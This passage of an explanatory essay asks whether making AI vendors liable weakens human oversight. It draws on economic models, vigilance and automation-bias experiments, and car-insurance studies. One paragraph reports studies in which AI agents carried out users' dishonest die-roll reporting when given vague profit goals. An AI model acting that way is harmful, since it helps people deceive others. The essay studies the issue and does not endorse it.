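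Lawton and colleagues expect many doctors to respond to being held liable by switching the AI off. Patients would then lose a system that might be better than the doctor, which is a different harm from the complacency people usually worry about. The paper gives no figures on how often this happens. It is an argument by clinicians, lawyers and engineers who have a stake in the answer. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a group of hospitals in Bradford, declares being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest.

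They still think doctors should be comfortable accepting liability for decisions they make with "genuine understanding and agency". They suggest, for example, an AI that predicts the results of each treatment and leaves the doctor and patient to choose. Their position partly agrees with the economists', because both sides would hold overseers liable for what they can control. The missed tumour was visible on the scan, so the radiologist had at least some control.

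### The vendor's moral hazard

Vendors can also take less care when someone else will bear the loss. In the model of a doctor checking an AI's predictions, a fully liable doctor pays less for an AI that makes more mistakes, which keeps the vendor from taking less care. This works only if the doctor knows roughly how many mistakes the AI makes.

Htin argues that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than their customers can. Solowey also compared who could prevent harm more cheaply, but reached the opposite conclusion about securities law. A developer can add features once, during training, that help people interpret a model's output. Without those features, each customer has to work out how to check the output, and some can't check it at all. If a hospital buys an AI because it detects patterns that no human can see, its doctors can't verify those patterns by examining the scan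 more closely.

Even so, Htin doesn't favour strict liability. He thinks it would hold developers liable for misuse far downstream and could stifle open-source development. He would keep negligence as the test but presume that a developer was careless when its system caused unexplained harm, unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. He also wants to make deployers liable for putting people in oversight roles without suitable training and tools.

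*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) uses a numerical example to show how the price can fail. A vendor sells a self-driving system with either low or high autonomy. Users of the more autonomous system have to step in less often, but they are less attentive and so do more harm when they do step in. Stepping in also takes effort, which the example values at 40. The last two columns show the vendor's profit if it sells to everyone.

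| Autonomy | Chance the user must step in | Harm if they do | Development cost | Expected social cost | Profit if users are liable | Profit if the vendor is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0.6 | 20 | 5 | 41 | 11 | −1 |
| High | 0.2 | 30 | 25 | 39 | 7 | 1 |

The social cost is the development cost plus the expected cost of stepping in. For low autonomy, this is 5 + 0.6 × (40 + 20) = 41. For high autonomy, it is slightly lower, at 39.

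A quarter of users are "naive", meaning they don't realise that their attention slips. They value the AI only for the effort it saves them, which is 0.4 × 40 = 16 with low autonomy and 0.8 × 40 = 32 with high autonomy. Obidzinski and Oytana treat these values as the prices at which everyone buys. If users bear all the harm, the vendor earns 16 − 5 = 11 from low autonomy and 32 − 25 = 7 from high autonomy, so it chooses low autonomy.

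High autonomy costs an extra 20 to develop and raises the price by 16. It also reduces expected harm from 12 to 6. That saving of 6 makes high autonomy worth building, but naive users won't pay extra for the reduction in harm. Under strict liability the vendor pays for the harm, so it keeps the saving. It loses 1 on low autonomy and earns 1 on high autonomy, so it chooses high autonomy.

### When liability slows adoption

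Strict liability also gives the vendor a reason to raise its price. The other three-quarters of users are "sophisticated" and know that they cause harm when they step in. These users will pay up to 42 for high autonomy if the vendor covers that harm. The vendor earns 0.75 × (42 − 6) − 25 = 2 by selling only to them, compared with 1 by selling to everyone. The naive users then go without a system that would have made them safer. Obidzinski and Oytana add that if development cost a little more, a liable vendor might not build the AI at all.

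Their numbers imply a larger problem than the one they describe. Sophisticated users would pay 26 for the low-autonomy system if the vendor covered the harm. Selling it only to them earns the vendor 0.75 × (26 − 12) − 5 = 5.5, more than any of its other options. The social cost is then 44.5, compared with 41 if users were liable and everyone had the low-autonomy system. With users liable, the vendor would have to cut the price from 16 to 14 to sell that system to everyone, because sophisticated users would count the extra harm against it. It would still earn 9, more than the 7 from high autonomy. In this example, strict liability produces the better system only if the vendor has to sell to everyone.

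The example also assumes that attention depends only on how autonomous the system is. Users can't choose to concentrate harder, so moving liability to the vendor can't make them less careful. Obidzinski and Oytana relax this assumption in an extension where users choose how attentive to be and all of them know their limits. In that case, the best rule is for the vendor to pay nothing. They don't solve the more realistic case, where only some users know their limits, but they expect a trade-off between a better system and more attentive users.

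Small aircraft show how much harm slower adoption can do. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that American manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and that this cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also increased sales of homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

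### How vendors and users have responded

Evidence that liability makes vendors more careful comes mainly from medical devices. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They judged safety from reports of deaths and injuries and from the text of patents. Devices introduced during and after major litigation were safer than earlier ones.

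Sued companies were also about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same category while the litigation lasted, which was about seven years on average. Applications recovered soon afterwards, other categories were unaffected, and patenting didn't decline. The companies may have delayed partly because a plaintiff can use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. A vendor facing a lawsuit over its AI might hesitate to release a fix for the same reason.

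A 2008 Supreme Court decision reduced liability by barring some state product liability claims over medical devices that had passed the strictest federal review. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020) found that approvals then increased more in high-risk categories than in low-risk ones. This suggests that manufacturers respond to liability, but it doesn't show that the additional devices were less safe.

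Vendors can also respond to their customers' fears. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2021) found that makers of CT scanners developed more technology to reduce radiation risk after press coverage of scanners that had given patients too much radiation. Galasso and Luo (2024) also cite an earlier finding that device patenting fell in states that reduced medical practitioners' liability. Doctors who can be sued may want safer equipment, which gives manufacturers a reason to invent it. This supports the argument that user liability influences vendors through the market.

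The most direct evidence on users goes against the case for vendor liability. In 1994 the US Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) compared accidents before and after manufacturers stopped being liable for an aircraft. Manufacturers could not change the design of aircraft they had already built, so any difference probably came from owners and pilots. The probability of an accident fell by about 11%. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, they found no effect. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft gave a similar estimate, but it was not statistically significant.

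Pilots risked their lives whether or not they could sue, yet they seem to have taken more care once they and their families no longer could. Much of that care came from avoiding risky flights. Night flying fell by about two-thirds, from a low base, and owners retired old aircraft sooner. Summarizing the published study in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok puts the fall in accidents at 13.6% and attributes it largely to modest changes in how much and when people flew. He also reports more use of seat belts and flight plans. A radiologist can't decline to read difficult scans, so the effect on someone in that position could be smaller.

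### Users who overrate the AI

The model so far assumed that the doctor knew the AI's accuracy. In the same 2025 paper, Obidzinski and Oytana also consider a doctor who overestimates it. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time but the doctor thinks it is right 96% of the time. The doctor then expects an error in 4% of cases instead of 10%. With the earlier numbers, the benefit the doctor expects from extra effort falls from 5 to 0.04 × 0.5 × 100 = 2. The marginal cost is still 20e, so effort falls from 0.25 to 0.10 even though the doctor is fully liable. Expected harm rises from 8.75 to 9.5.

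Full user liability may therefore no longer be the best rule. But moving liability to the vendor doesn't correct the doctor's mistake, and it directly reduces checking further. If the doctor's share of liability falls to half and their beliefs stay the same, their effort drops to 0.05.

Vendor liability can raise the doctor's effort only by changing the product. Obidzinski and Oytana interpret in most detail the case where the doctor's estimate of the AI's accuracy rises faster than its true accuracy. The doctor then overpays for each improvement, and under full user liability the vendor invests too much in accuracy. If the vendor has to bear part of the losses, it gives more weight to the losses an improvement actually prevents and chooses a lower accuracy. The doctor sees a less reliable AI and has more reason to check it. Overall effort rises if this outweighs the effect of the doctor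 bearing a smaller share of the losses.

That condition is hard to meet. In the running example, the doctor's effort is 2.5 times their liability share times the error rate they perceive. If the share falls from 1 to 0.8, the perceived error rate has to rise from 4% to more than 5% before effort increases. If the share falls to 0.5, the perceived error rate has to exceed 8%.

More checking may not reduce harm either. Suppose the doctor's share falls to 0.8 and the vendor reduces true accuracy from 0.90 to 0.89, which the doctor perceives as a fall from 0.96 to 0.94. The doctor's effort rises from 0.10 to 0.12, but expected harm also rises, from 9.5 to 10.34, because the AI makes more errors and the extra checking prevents few of them. Society could benefit overall only if the vendor saved enough money by building a less accurate AI.

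If the doctor's estimate of the AI's accuracy rises more slowly than its true accuracy, the vendor invests too little when the user bears all the liability. This seems the more likely case for systems that are already very accurate, because the estimate can't go above 100%. A doctor who rates a 90% accurate system at 96% can raise that estimate by only 4 points, while true accuracy can rise by 10. Making the vendor pay then has an uncertain effect on accuracy, because the vendor wants fewer errors but also bears part of the cost when a better AI leads the doctor to check less.

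Telling the doctor the AI's true accuracy would restore effort to 0.25 without shifting any liability. Obidzinski and Oytana note that a monopolist has no reason to do this, because the doctor's mistaken belief makes its product look better. Doctors can also underrate the AI. Obidzinski and Oytana cite research suggesting that radiologists make too little use of AI predictions, and a fully liable doctor with this bias would check too much.

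The 2025 result shows that vendor liability need not reduce vigilance, but its supporters would find the result awkward to rely on. In this model, a doctor who bears a smaller share of the loss checks more only if the AI gets less accurate, so vendor liability cannot produce both a better AI and a more careful doctor. Supporters who want vendor liability because it would make AI safer should expect some loss of vigilance, and need to argue that the improvement in the AI outweighs that loss.

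## The case that attention limits vigilance more than liability does

Supporters of user liability and supporters of vendor liability mostly agree that overseers would catch more errors if they had more reason to try. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, are less sure. Since the 1940s they have found that people are bad at watching for rare failures, even when they want to do well. If attention fades no matter who is liable, moving liability to the vendor would reduce vigilance only slightly. Experiments support much of this position, but they also show that some kinds of pressure make people watch a machine more closely.

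### Watching for rare failures

During the Second World War, British radar operators looking for submarines seemed to miss more signals the longer they had been on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced this decline in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26–28% in each later one. Psychologists call this effect the vigilance decrement.

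Mackworth also found that telling volunteers whether they had caught each jump largely prevented the decline, and that telephoning them halfway through to ask them to do better restored their performance for a while. So they were still able to pay closer attention. But people who oversee AI seldom get such feedback. A radiologist, for example, may not learn about a missed tumour for months.

People are more likely to miss rare targets, even in short sessions. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find target objects in cluttered pictures. They missed about 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this to AI. A more accurate system makes fewer errors, but people miss a larger share of those that remain, so verifying its output can become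 more expensive as it improves. The paper also cites Bastani and Cachon, who showed that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

In the version of the doctor model where a check exposes the AI's mistakes, a fully liable doctor puts in less effort as the AI becomes more accurate. The effort is 0.5 when the AI is 90% accurate, and keeping it there with a 99% accurate AI would require the doctor to pay ten times the harm. Compensation rules can't require that, because they stop at the full loss. The lower effort is efficient in the model, so it is a problem only for someone who wants vigilance to stay constant. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that even motivated supervisors can check only a limited amount.

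Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then ask the same operators to monitor the automation and take over in the situations that were too hard to automate. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators who rarely run the plant by hand also lose the skills they would need in an emergency. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't restore those skills, although it might persuade an employer to pay for practice. Bainbridge thought the most reliable automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training.

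### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Automation complacency, reduced monitoring of a system that usually works, appears mainly when people have other things to do. In a typical experiment, participants steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitors the engines. They miss many of the system's failures, but catch nearly all of them when checking the engines is their only task.

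Automation bias produces omission errors, where people miss a problem because a decision aid didn't flag it, and commission errors, where they follow the aid despite contrary evidence. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey trace both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. Each time the system works, people have less reason to look at it, and failures are too rare to correct the habit. The reviewers found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice and instructions don't reliably remove them.

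Moral hazard plays little part in this explanation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, likewise describe overreliance as usually unintended. They say people accept wrong output because they lack time and mental capacity, and seldom because they want to hand off responsibility. Their account summarizes earlier research and does not test what happens when responsibility moves. If complacency comes from dividing attention between tasks, liability could still matter, because people may give more attention to tasks where a mistake would have worse consequences for them.

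Skitka measured how large the errors can be in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated missions, keeping a marker on a moving target while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced all but six of the events and recommended responses. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students knew that those instruments were always accurate, yet they followed the aid an average of 3.92 times out of six, and almost a quarter of them followed it every time.

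Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain this, because students estimated its reliability at about 81% when it was actually 94%. The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The harm came mostly when the aid failed. Skitka inferred vigilance from missed events, which is a reasonable way to measure checking, but the students lost nothing by missing one.

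### Having to explain a mistake

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar flight task and told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their responses made fewer omission and commission errors, but those who had to answer for their speed or for how well they kept on target did not.

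The experiment is strong evidence that consequences affect how well people monitor. It also suggests that people who are held accountable attend to whatever they will have to explain. A radiologist who is liable for missed tumours, but discusses the number of scans read with a manager every week, may focus more on the number. But the students faced only an interview, so the experiment didn't measure how much a financial penalty would add.

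Professionals responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put airline pilots through simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and feeling accountable may not have caused the extra care. Perhaps most pilots already felt so responsible for the aircraft that an experimenter's demand added little. If radiologists already feel that responsible too, changing their liability might have little effect on their performance.

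Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), helps explain the mixed results. Accountability improves judgment most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reached their decisions. People who know the audience's opinion tend to shift towards it, and people who learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves tend to defend what they did.

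Legal liability meets some of these conditions. A radiologist knows before opening a scan that the patient could sue. In negligence cases, courts also examine how the radiologist worked, so liability is closer to the useful kind of accountability than to a rule based only on the outcome. But courts review only cases that ended in harm and a lawsuit, often years later. A radiologist who expects a court to side with the software could also decide that agreeing with it is safer, even when it is wrong.

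Most of the research in that review concerned people answering to other people. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found only two earlier experiments on accountability with automation. Wilkins then had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half thought nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and how well they scored, but the game measured cooperation rather than how well people checked the automation's work.

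*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment closer to oversight, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with help from an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. An aid that is wrong 40% of the time fails far more often than a medical AI that misses one tumour in several hundred, so this result is weak evidence about rare failures.

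### Money at stake

Liability costs money, so experiments that pay people for accuracy are closer to the question than those that threaten them with an interview. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, set out why payment should matter. A person can accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A correct answer earns them γ, a wrong one costs them β, and working it out costs λ in effort. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, someone who cares only about the payoff accepts the AI's answer when:

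P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a radiologist working alone is right 95% of the time, gains 2 from a correct reading, loses 8 from a wrong one, and puts in effort worth 1. The last term is then 1/10, so the radiologist accepts the reading of any AI that is at least 85% accurate. If the vendor takes over three-quarters of the loss from a wrong reading, β falls from 8 to 2, the last term rises to 1/4, and the radiologist accepts any AI that is at least 70% accurate. Even a radiologist who bears the whole loss will therefore accept some AIs that are less accurate than they are.

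In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs while seeing an AI's suggestions. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. Another earned 3p, plus a 3p bonus if they had chosen to work the answer out themselves. The last group also earned 3p, plus a 6p bonus for independent work that applied only to photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Correct answers |
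|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every photograph | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses changed how people worked far more than how well they did. Many people who were eligible for a bonus on every photograph chose to "solve" the photograph and then entered the answer the AI had just shown them. Some admitted that they did this for the money. The targeted bonus was more useful, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on photographs where people usually outperform the AI. An employer who rewards visible signs of checking, such as time on a page or a second click, could easily end up paying people who show those signs without checking.

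In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested what happens when people can also lose money. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, and participants were free to decline any question. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

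In the experiment that introduced these payments, people with money at stake asked the AI for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for those without. They got 17% of answers right, compared with 10%. In the next experiment, which reminded participants of the stakes before every question, the payments reduced requests from 5.27 to 4.53 and raised correct answers from 11% to 16%. People without access to the AI got about 28% right when nothing was at stake, so the payments recovered between a third and two-fifths of the accuracy lost through access to bad advice.

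Participants still relied on the AI much too often. In the experiment that introduced the payments, those who could use the AI and had money at stake declined only 2% of the questions. On average they lost about 6 cents per question, although they would have lost nothing by declining every question. Marcoccia and colleagues measured how often people sought advice, declined and answered correctly. They didn't record how carefully anyone examined the advice, but a person who stops relying on a bad source is doing part of what an overseer should do.

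Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports a bigger response in research by Gideon Nave and a colleague, where participants who were paid for accuracy and got immediate feedback on each answer were far more likely to override incorrect AI advice. The feedback may explain part of this response, as it did in Mackworth's clock test, and a liability rule doesn't provide feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues note that incentives did not eliminate the tendency in this research for people who consulted a faulty AI to become less accurate and more confident.

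Some experiments found no benefit from paying people to be accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), unassisted raters were correct 68.9% of the time with a bonus for accuracy and 67.3% without it. Raters with AI assistance did slightly worse with the bonus. Chance could explain both differences, and the bonus did not significantly reduce overreliance on the AI. The paper acknowledges earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which higher pay did reduce overreliance.

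*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) reports a result that is awkward for both sides: people with more at stake took longer over each diagnosis, as the economic argument predicts, but went along with an AI's mistakes more often. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, helped by an AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 images. One group thought they could lose a £1.50 bonus and that the disease was mild, while the other thought they could lose £4.50 and that it was life-threatening. Johnson suggests that pressure made uncertain people defer to the AI.

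The result needs replication because the study had so few participants. But it does show why the time people spend checking can be a poor measure of how many errors they catch. Unlike the doctor in the economic model, real people can try harder and still miss an error, or talk themselves out of a correct answer.

### Sharing the work with a machine

People often put in less effort when others are working on the same task, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Lean Back or Lean In* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested whether people also do this when working with a robot. Forty-two people inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. Towards the end, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, compared with 3.3 for people working with the robot. The two groups spent about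 the same time and examined about the same area of the boards, so those working with the robot seem to have looked at some defects without noticing them. A manager or insurer could not have detected this from a log of their activity.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each for mathematical ability. The applications were based on real test scores, so each had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters no AI or an AI that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate, or almost perfect, and told them which they had. All could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The figures below combine the average for recruiters without AI with the estimated effect of each system. They exclude the practice rounds and 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

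| AI's own accuracy | Followed the AI | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 seconds | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 seconds | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 seconds | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 18.8 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate one. The difference is statistically significant, and time spent is a direct measure of effort. The number of sections they opened didn't differ significantly. Everyone had the same bonus, so the AI's accuracy alone changed how long recruiters spent on each application.

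The effect on decisions is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). When Dell'Acqua also counted the recruiters' confidence, on a ten-point scale, the group with the worse AI scored 0.21 points higher, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of that difference.

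The table also suggests that the recruiters with the better AI overrode it too often, rather than paying too little attention. They overrode roughly a quarter of its recommendations and were right about 74% of the time, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every one. Checking more carefully would have helped only if they could tell which recommendations were wrong, and recruiters who got 72% right on their own mostly couldn't.

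A mathematical model in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) can be used to roughly compare the effects of believing in an AI with those of liability. In one example, every five extra minutes of checking cuts the expected loss from missed errors to about 37% of its previous level. A worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are then spends about 11.5 minutes less on each task. The additional missed errors cause a loss equivalent to 45 minutes, so the net loss is about 33.5 minutes per task.

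A worker with accurate beliefs who bears only a tenth of the loss would cut checking by the same 12 minutes, because the decision depends on the error rate they expect multiplied by their share of the loss. By that arithmetic, a vendor's sales brochure that convinces overseers a system is nearly flawless could reduce checking as much as relieving them of 90% of their liability.

### Responsibility and honesty

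Many employed overseers have little money at stake, so their sense of responsibility may matter more than their share of a court judgment. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked in *Don't blame me* whether people still feel responsible when a machine narrows their choices. They had 274 people monitor videos of an autonomous delivery drone and choose how to resolve ten dangerous situations. Each person could choose from all six possible actions, or from only four, two or one because an AI blocked the rest. In the last situation, every available action led to a crash, and participants then rated who was responsible.

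People with one available action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants' ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ between groups. A court must divide the whole loss between the overseer and the vendor, but people apparently don't divide responsibility this way, since an overseer can feel less responsible without seeing the developer as more responsible. Perhaps the reverse also holds, and making a vendor liable would leave an overseer feeling as responsible as before, but this is a guess.

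Faas and colleagues' main finding concerns participants' opinions, which they collected by questionnaire after a simulation in which no one could be hurt. They also recorded decisions. People with one available action chose faster and more accurately, but only because the AI had removed all the wrong answers before the final crash. The study did not measure how closely anyone watched the drone.

Delegating to a machine can also weaken moral restraint. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12–16% chose full honesty when they gave an AI a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. When people had to give the AI explicit rules,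 and so spell out any cheating, about three-quarters were honest.

These experiments measured honesty, so their results bear on liability only indirectly. The participants wanted the machine to do something wrong and profited when it did, whereas an overseer who misses a tumour gains at most a little time. If concern for patients keeps employed radiologists checking when their insurers would pay anyway, then anything that makes the decision feel less like their own could weaken that concern. Vendor liability might have this effect, but showing radiologists the AI's conclusion before the scan might have a stronger one.

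Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn against giving overseers responsibility for harm they have no power to prevent. They distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting a single report, from systemic oversight, where someone looks for patterns across many decisions and has the system redesigned or retrained. Limits on attention affect real-time oversight most. A hospital that reviews a month of readings doesn't need anyone to stay alert for a rare event, but it needs to pay for the review. Making the hospital liable could therefore improve oversight even if no penalty could make its radiologists more attentive.

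### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied who pays for a missed AI error and then measured how carefully people check the AI's output. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether vendor liability weakens oversight.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) comes close to testing the legal side of this question. It teaches mock jurors different rules for dividing damages, including joint and several liability, and asks them to divide the fault for an accident between the victim, the deployer and the user. In one part, the user has no money, so the victim can recover only what the deployer owes. But the jurors judge an accident that has already happened and have no AI to oversee, so the study measures their opinions about fault, not their vigilance.

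The payment experiments provide closer behavioural evidence, but they vary whether there is a loss at all. When Marcoccia and colleagues removed the penalty for a wrong answer, nobody else paid it. When vendor liability protects a person, their mistake still hurts someone and costs a company money, and guilt about either could keep them checking. *Counting the Bandages* suggests varying the stakes to separate people who trust an AI too much from people who check little because they have little to lose from an error. That would be useful, but it wouldn't test what happens when a vendor bears the loss.

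Researchers could test this directly by giving every overseer the same AI, with the same planted errors, and taking $10 from another participant for each error the overseer misses. The victim would always get the $10 back, but the overseer would be randomly assigned to pay all, half or none of it, with a company paying the rest. The researchers would record which evidence each overseer opened, how long they looked at it and how many planted errors they caught. Another group could pay the full amount but be told that the company "takes responsibility", which would separate the effect of the money from that of the announcement.

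The sessions would also have to be long and the errors rare. Experiments on incentives have mostly used short tasks with frequent errors. Johnson's AI was wrong on 30% of the images, and Holstein's participants worked for five minutes. The classic work on vigilance used rare signals but no penalties. Mackworth's volunteers, who had no money at stake, watched for two hours and missed more signals as time went on. A radiologist late in a shift faces both rare errors and possible liability, and neither line of research has tested how much liability helps by then.

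## Do insured drivers take less care?

Governments and employers have often changed who pays for a car crash, so research on drivers can partly substitute for the missing experiment on AI oversight. The comparison is useful because a driver's attention is as hard to observe as that of someone reading a scan. Many economists have found that people crash more when a crash costs them less. Others found no difference, including one who tracked drivers' behavior rather than crashes.

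### Riskier drivers buy more cover

Drivers with generous insurance tend to have more accidents than drivers with little. Moral hazard would explain this, but so would adverse selection, in which riskier drivers choose to buy more cover. Suppose 1,000 cautious drivers each have a 10% chance of crashing this year, and 1,000 reckless drivers each have a 20% chance. If the reckless drivers buy full cover and the cautious ones buy the minimum, fully insured drivers will crash twice as often, although insurance hasn't changed how anyone drives. Similarly, if the hospitals with the most overstretched radiologists were the keenest to get an indemnity from a vendor, indemnified hospitals would miss more tumours even if the indemnities had no effect on checking.

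Experience rating can also hide moral hazard, because drivers who crash often may face a higher bill for their next crash than careful drivers do. *Identifying Moral Hazard in Car Insurance Contracts* (Weisburd, 2012) explains that a simple comparison of drivers will then make financial penalties look less effective than they are.

Weisburd also reviews earlier attempts to solve these problems, which had mixed results. In 2003, Abbring and colleagues reasoned that if money affects care, drivers should be less likely to crash just after an accident, because another one would cost them more. They found no such change. Two later teams found moral hazard in Dutch and French data. Schneider estimated that moral hazard raised the accident rate of leased New York taxis by 16%, but drivers choose whether to lease or own, so selection may explain part of the difference.

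An insurance programme can both attract safer drivers and make them drive more safely. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied an American insurer that offered drivers a chance of a discount if they let it monitor them for a while. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who signed up became 30% safer while they were monitored. Simply comparing monitored and unmonitored drivers would therefore have overstated the programme's effect on driving.

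### Forcing drivers to insure

New laws can change how many people have insurance, regardless of whether they would have chosen it. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) compared the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when most of them made car insurance compulsory. In states that kept the ordinary fault-based system, these laws required cover for harm to other people. Drivers were as liable as before, but previously uninsured drivers now had an insurer to pay their victims.

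Cohen and Dehejia used compulsory insurance laws as an instrument, meaning something that changes how many drivers have insurance but doesn't otherwise affect traffic deaths. They first estimated that the laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. They then estimated that each percentage-point drop in that share raised traffic deaths by about 2%. This estimate applies only to people who bought insurance because the law made them.

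The effect seems too large for moral hazard alone. If the newly insured made up 1% of drivers and had been causing 1% of deaths, they would have to cause three times as many to raise the total by 2%. A smaller drop in care would be enough if people who avoid insurance are already unusually dangerous drivers, as Cohen and Dehejia think they may be, or if they drive more once insured. Some were probably also judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the harm they caused, so insurance only covered debts they would not have paid anyway.

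Other results in the paper are weaker. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the four years around each law, the estimate shrank to about a fifth of its size and was no longer statistically significant. The laws themselves had no clear effect on deaths across 803 annual state figures. Cohen and Dehejia's explanation is that people who stayed uninsured, now illegally, drove more carefully and offset some of the harm. The 2% estimate comes from the 489 figures for which data on uninsured drivers existed.

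### Taking away the right to sue

Cohen and Dehejia's other result is closer to the question about vendors because it concerns liability itself. Under a no-fault system, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, whoever caused the crash. In return, the law restricts lawsuits against the driver at fault. Most American versions allow these lawsuits for serious injuries, defined by the size of the medical bills or by a description such as permanent disfigurement. Sixteen states had adopted no-fault by 1975.

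Most states that adopted no-fault insurance made insurance compulsory at the same time, so earlier researchers couldn't tell which change had mattered. Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed lawsuits. They concluded that no-fault raised traffic deaths by about 6%, or 2,400 to 3,200 a year if it applied to the whole country. States with tighter limits on lawsuits had larger increases, as one would expect if liability makes people careful. But in the four years around each law, the increase was less than a third as large and could have been chance.

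*Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), a summary of the same working paper by its publisher, NBER, puts the increase at about 10%, or 5,160 to 6,450 deaths. This range and the lower one in the paper's text come from the same data. Multiplying the main estimate in Cohen and Dehejia's results, 2.58 extra deaths per 100,000 people, by a US population of 200 million gives 5,160, and 250 million gives 6,450. The lower range looks like 6% of the 40,000 to 53,000 people who died on American roads each year.

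The summary's percentage is closer to what the estimate implies. An average state in the data had roughly 21 road deaths per 100,000 people, so 2.58 more would be an increase of about 12%. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) still kept the 6% figure in the abstract of the journal version, but the gap is a reason not to treat it as precise.

### Studies that disagree about no-fault

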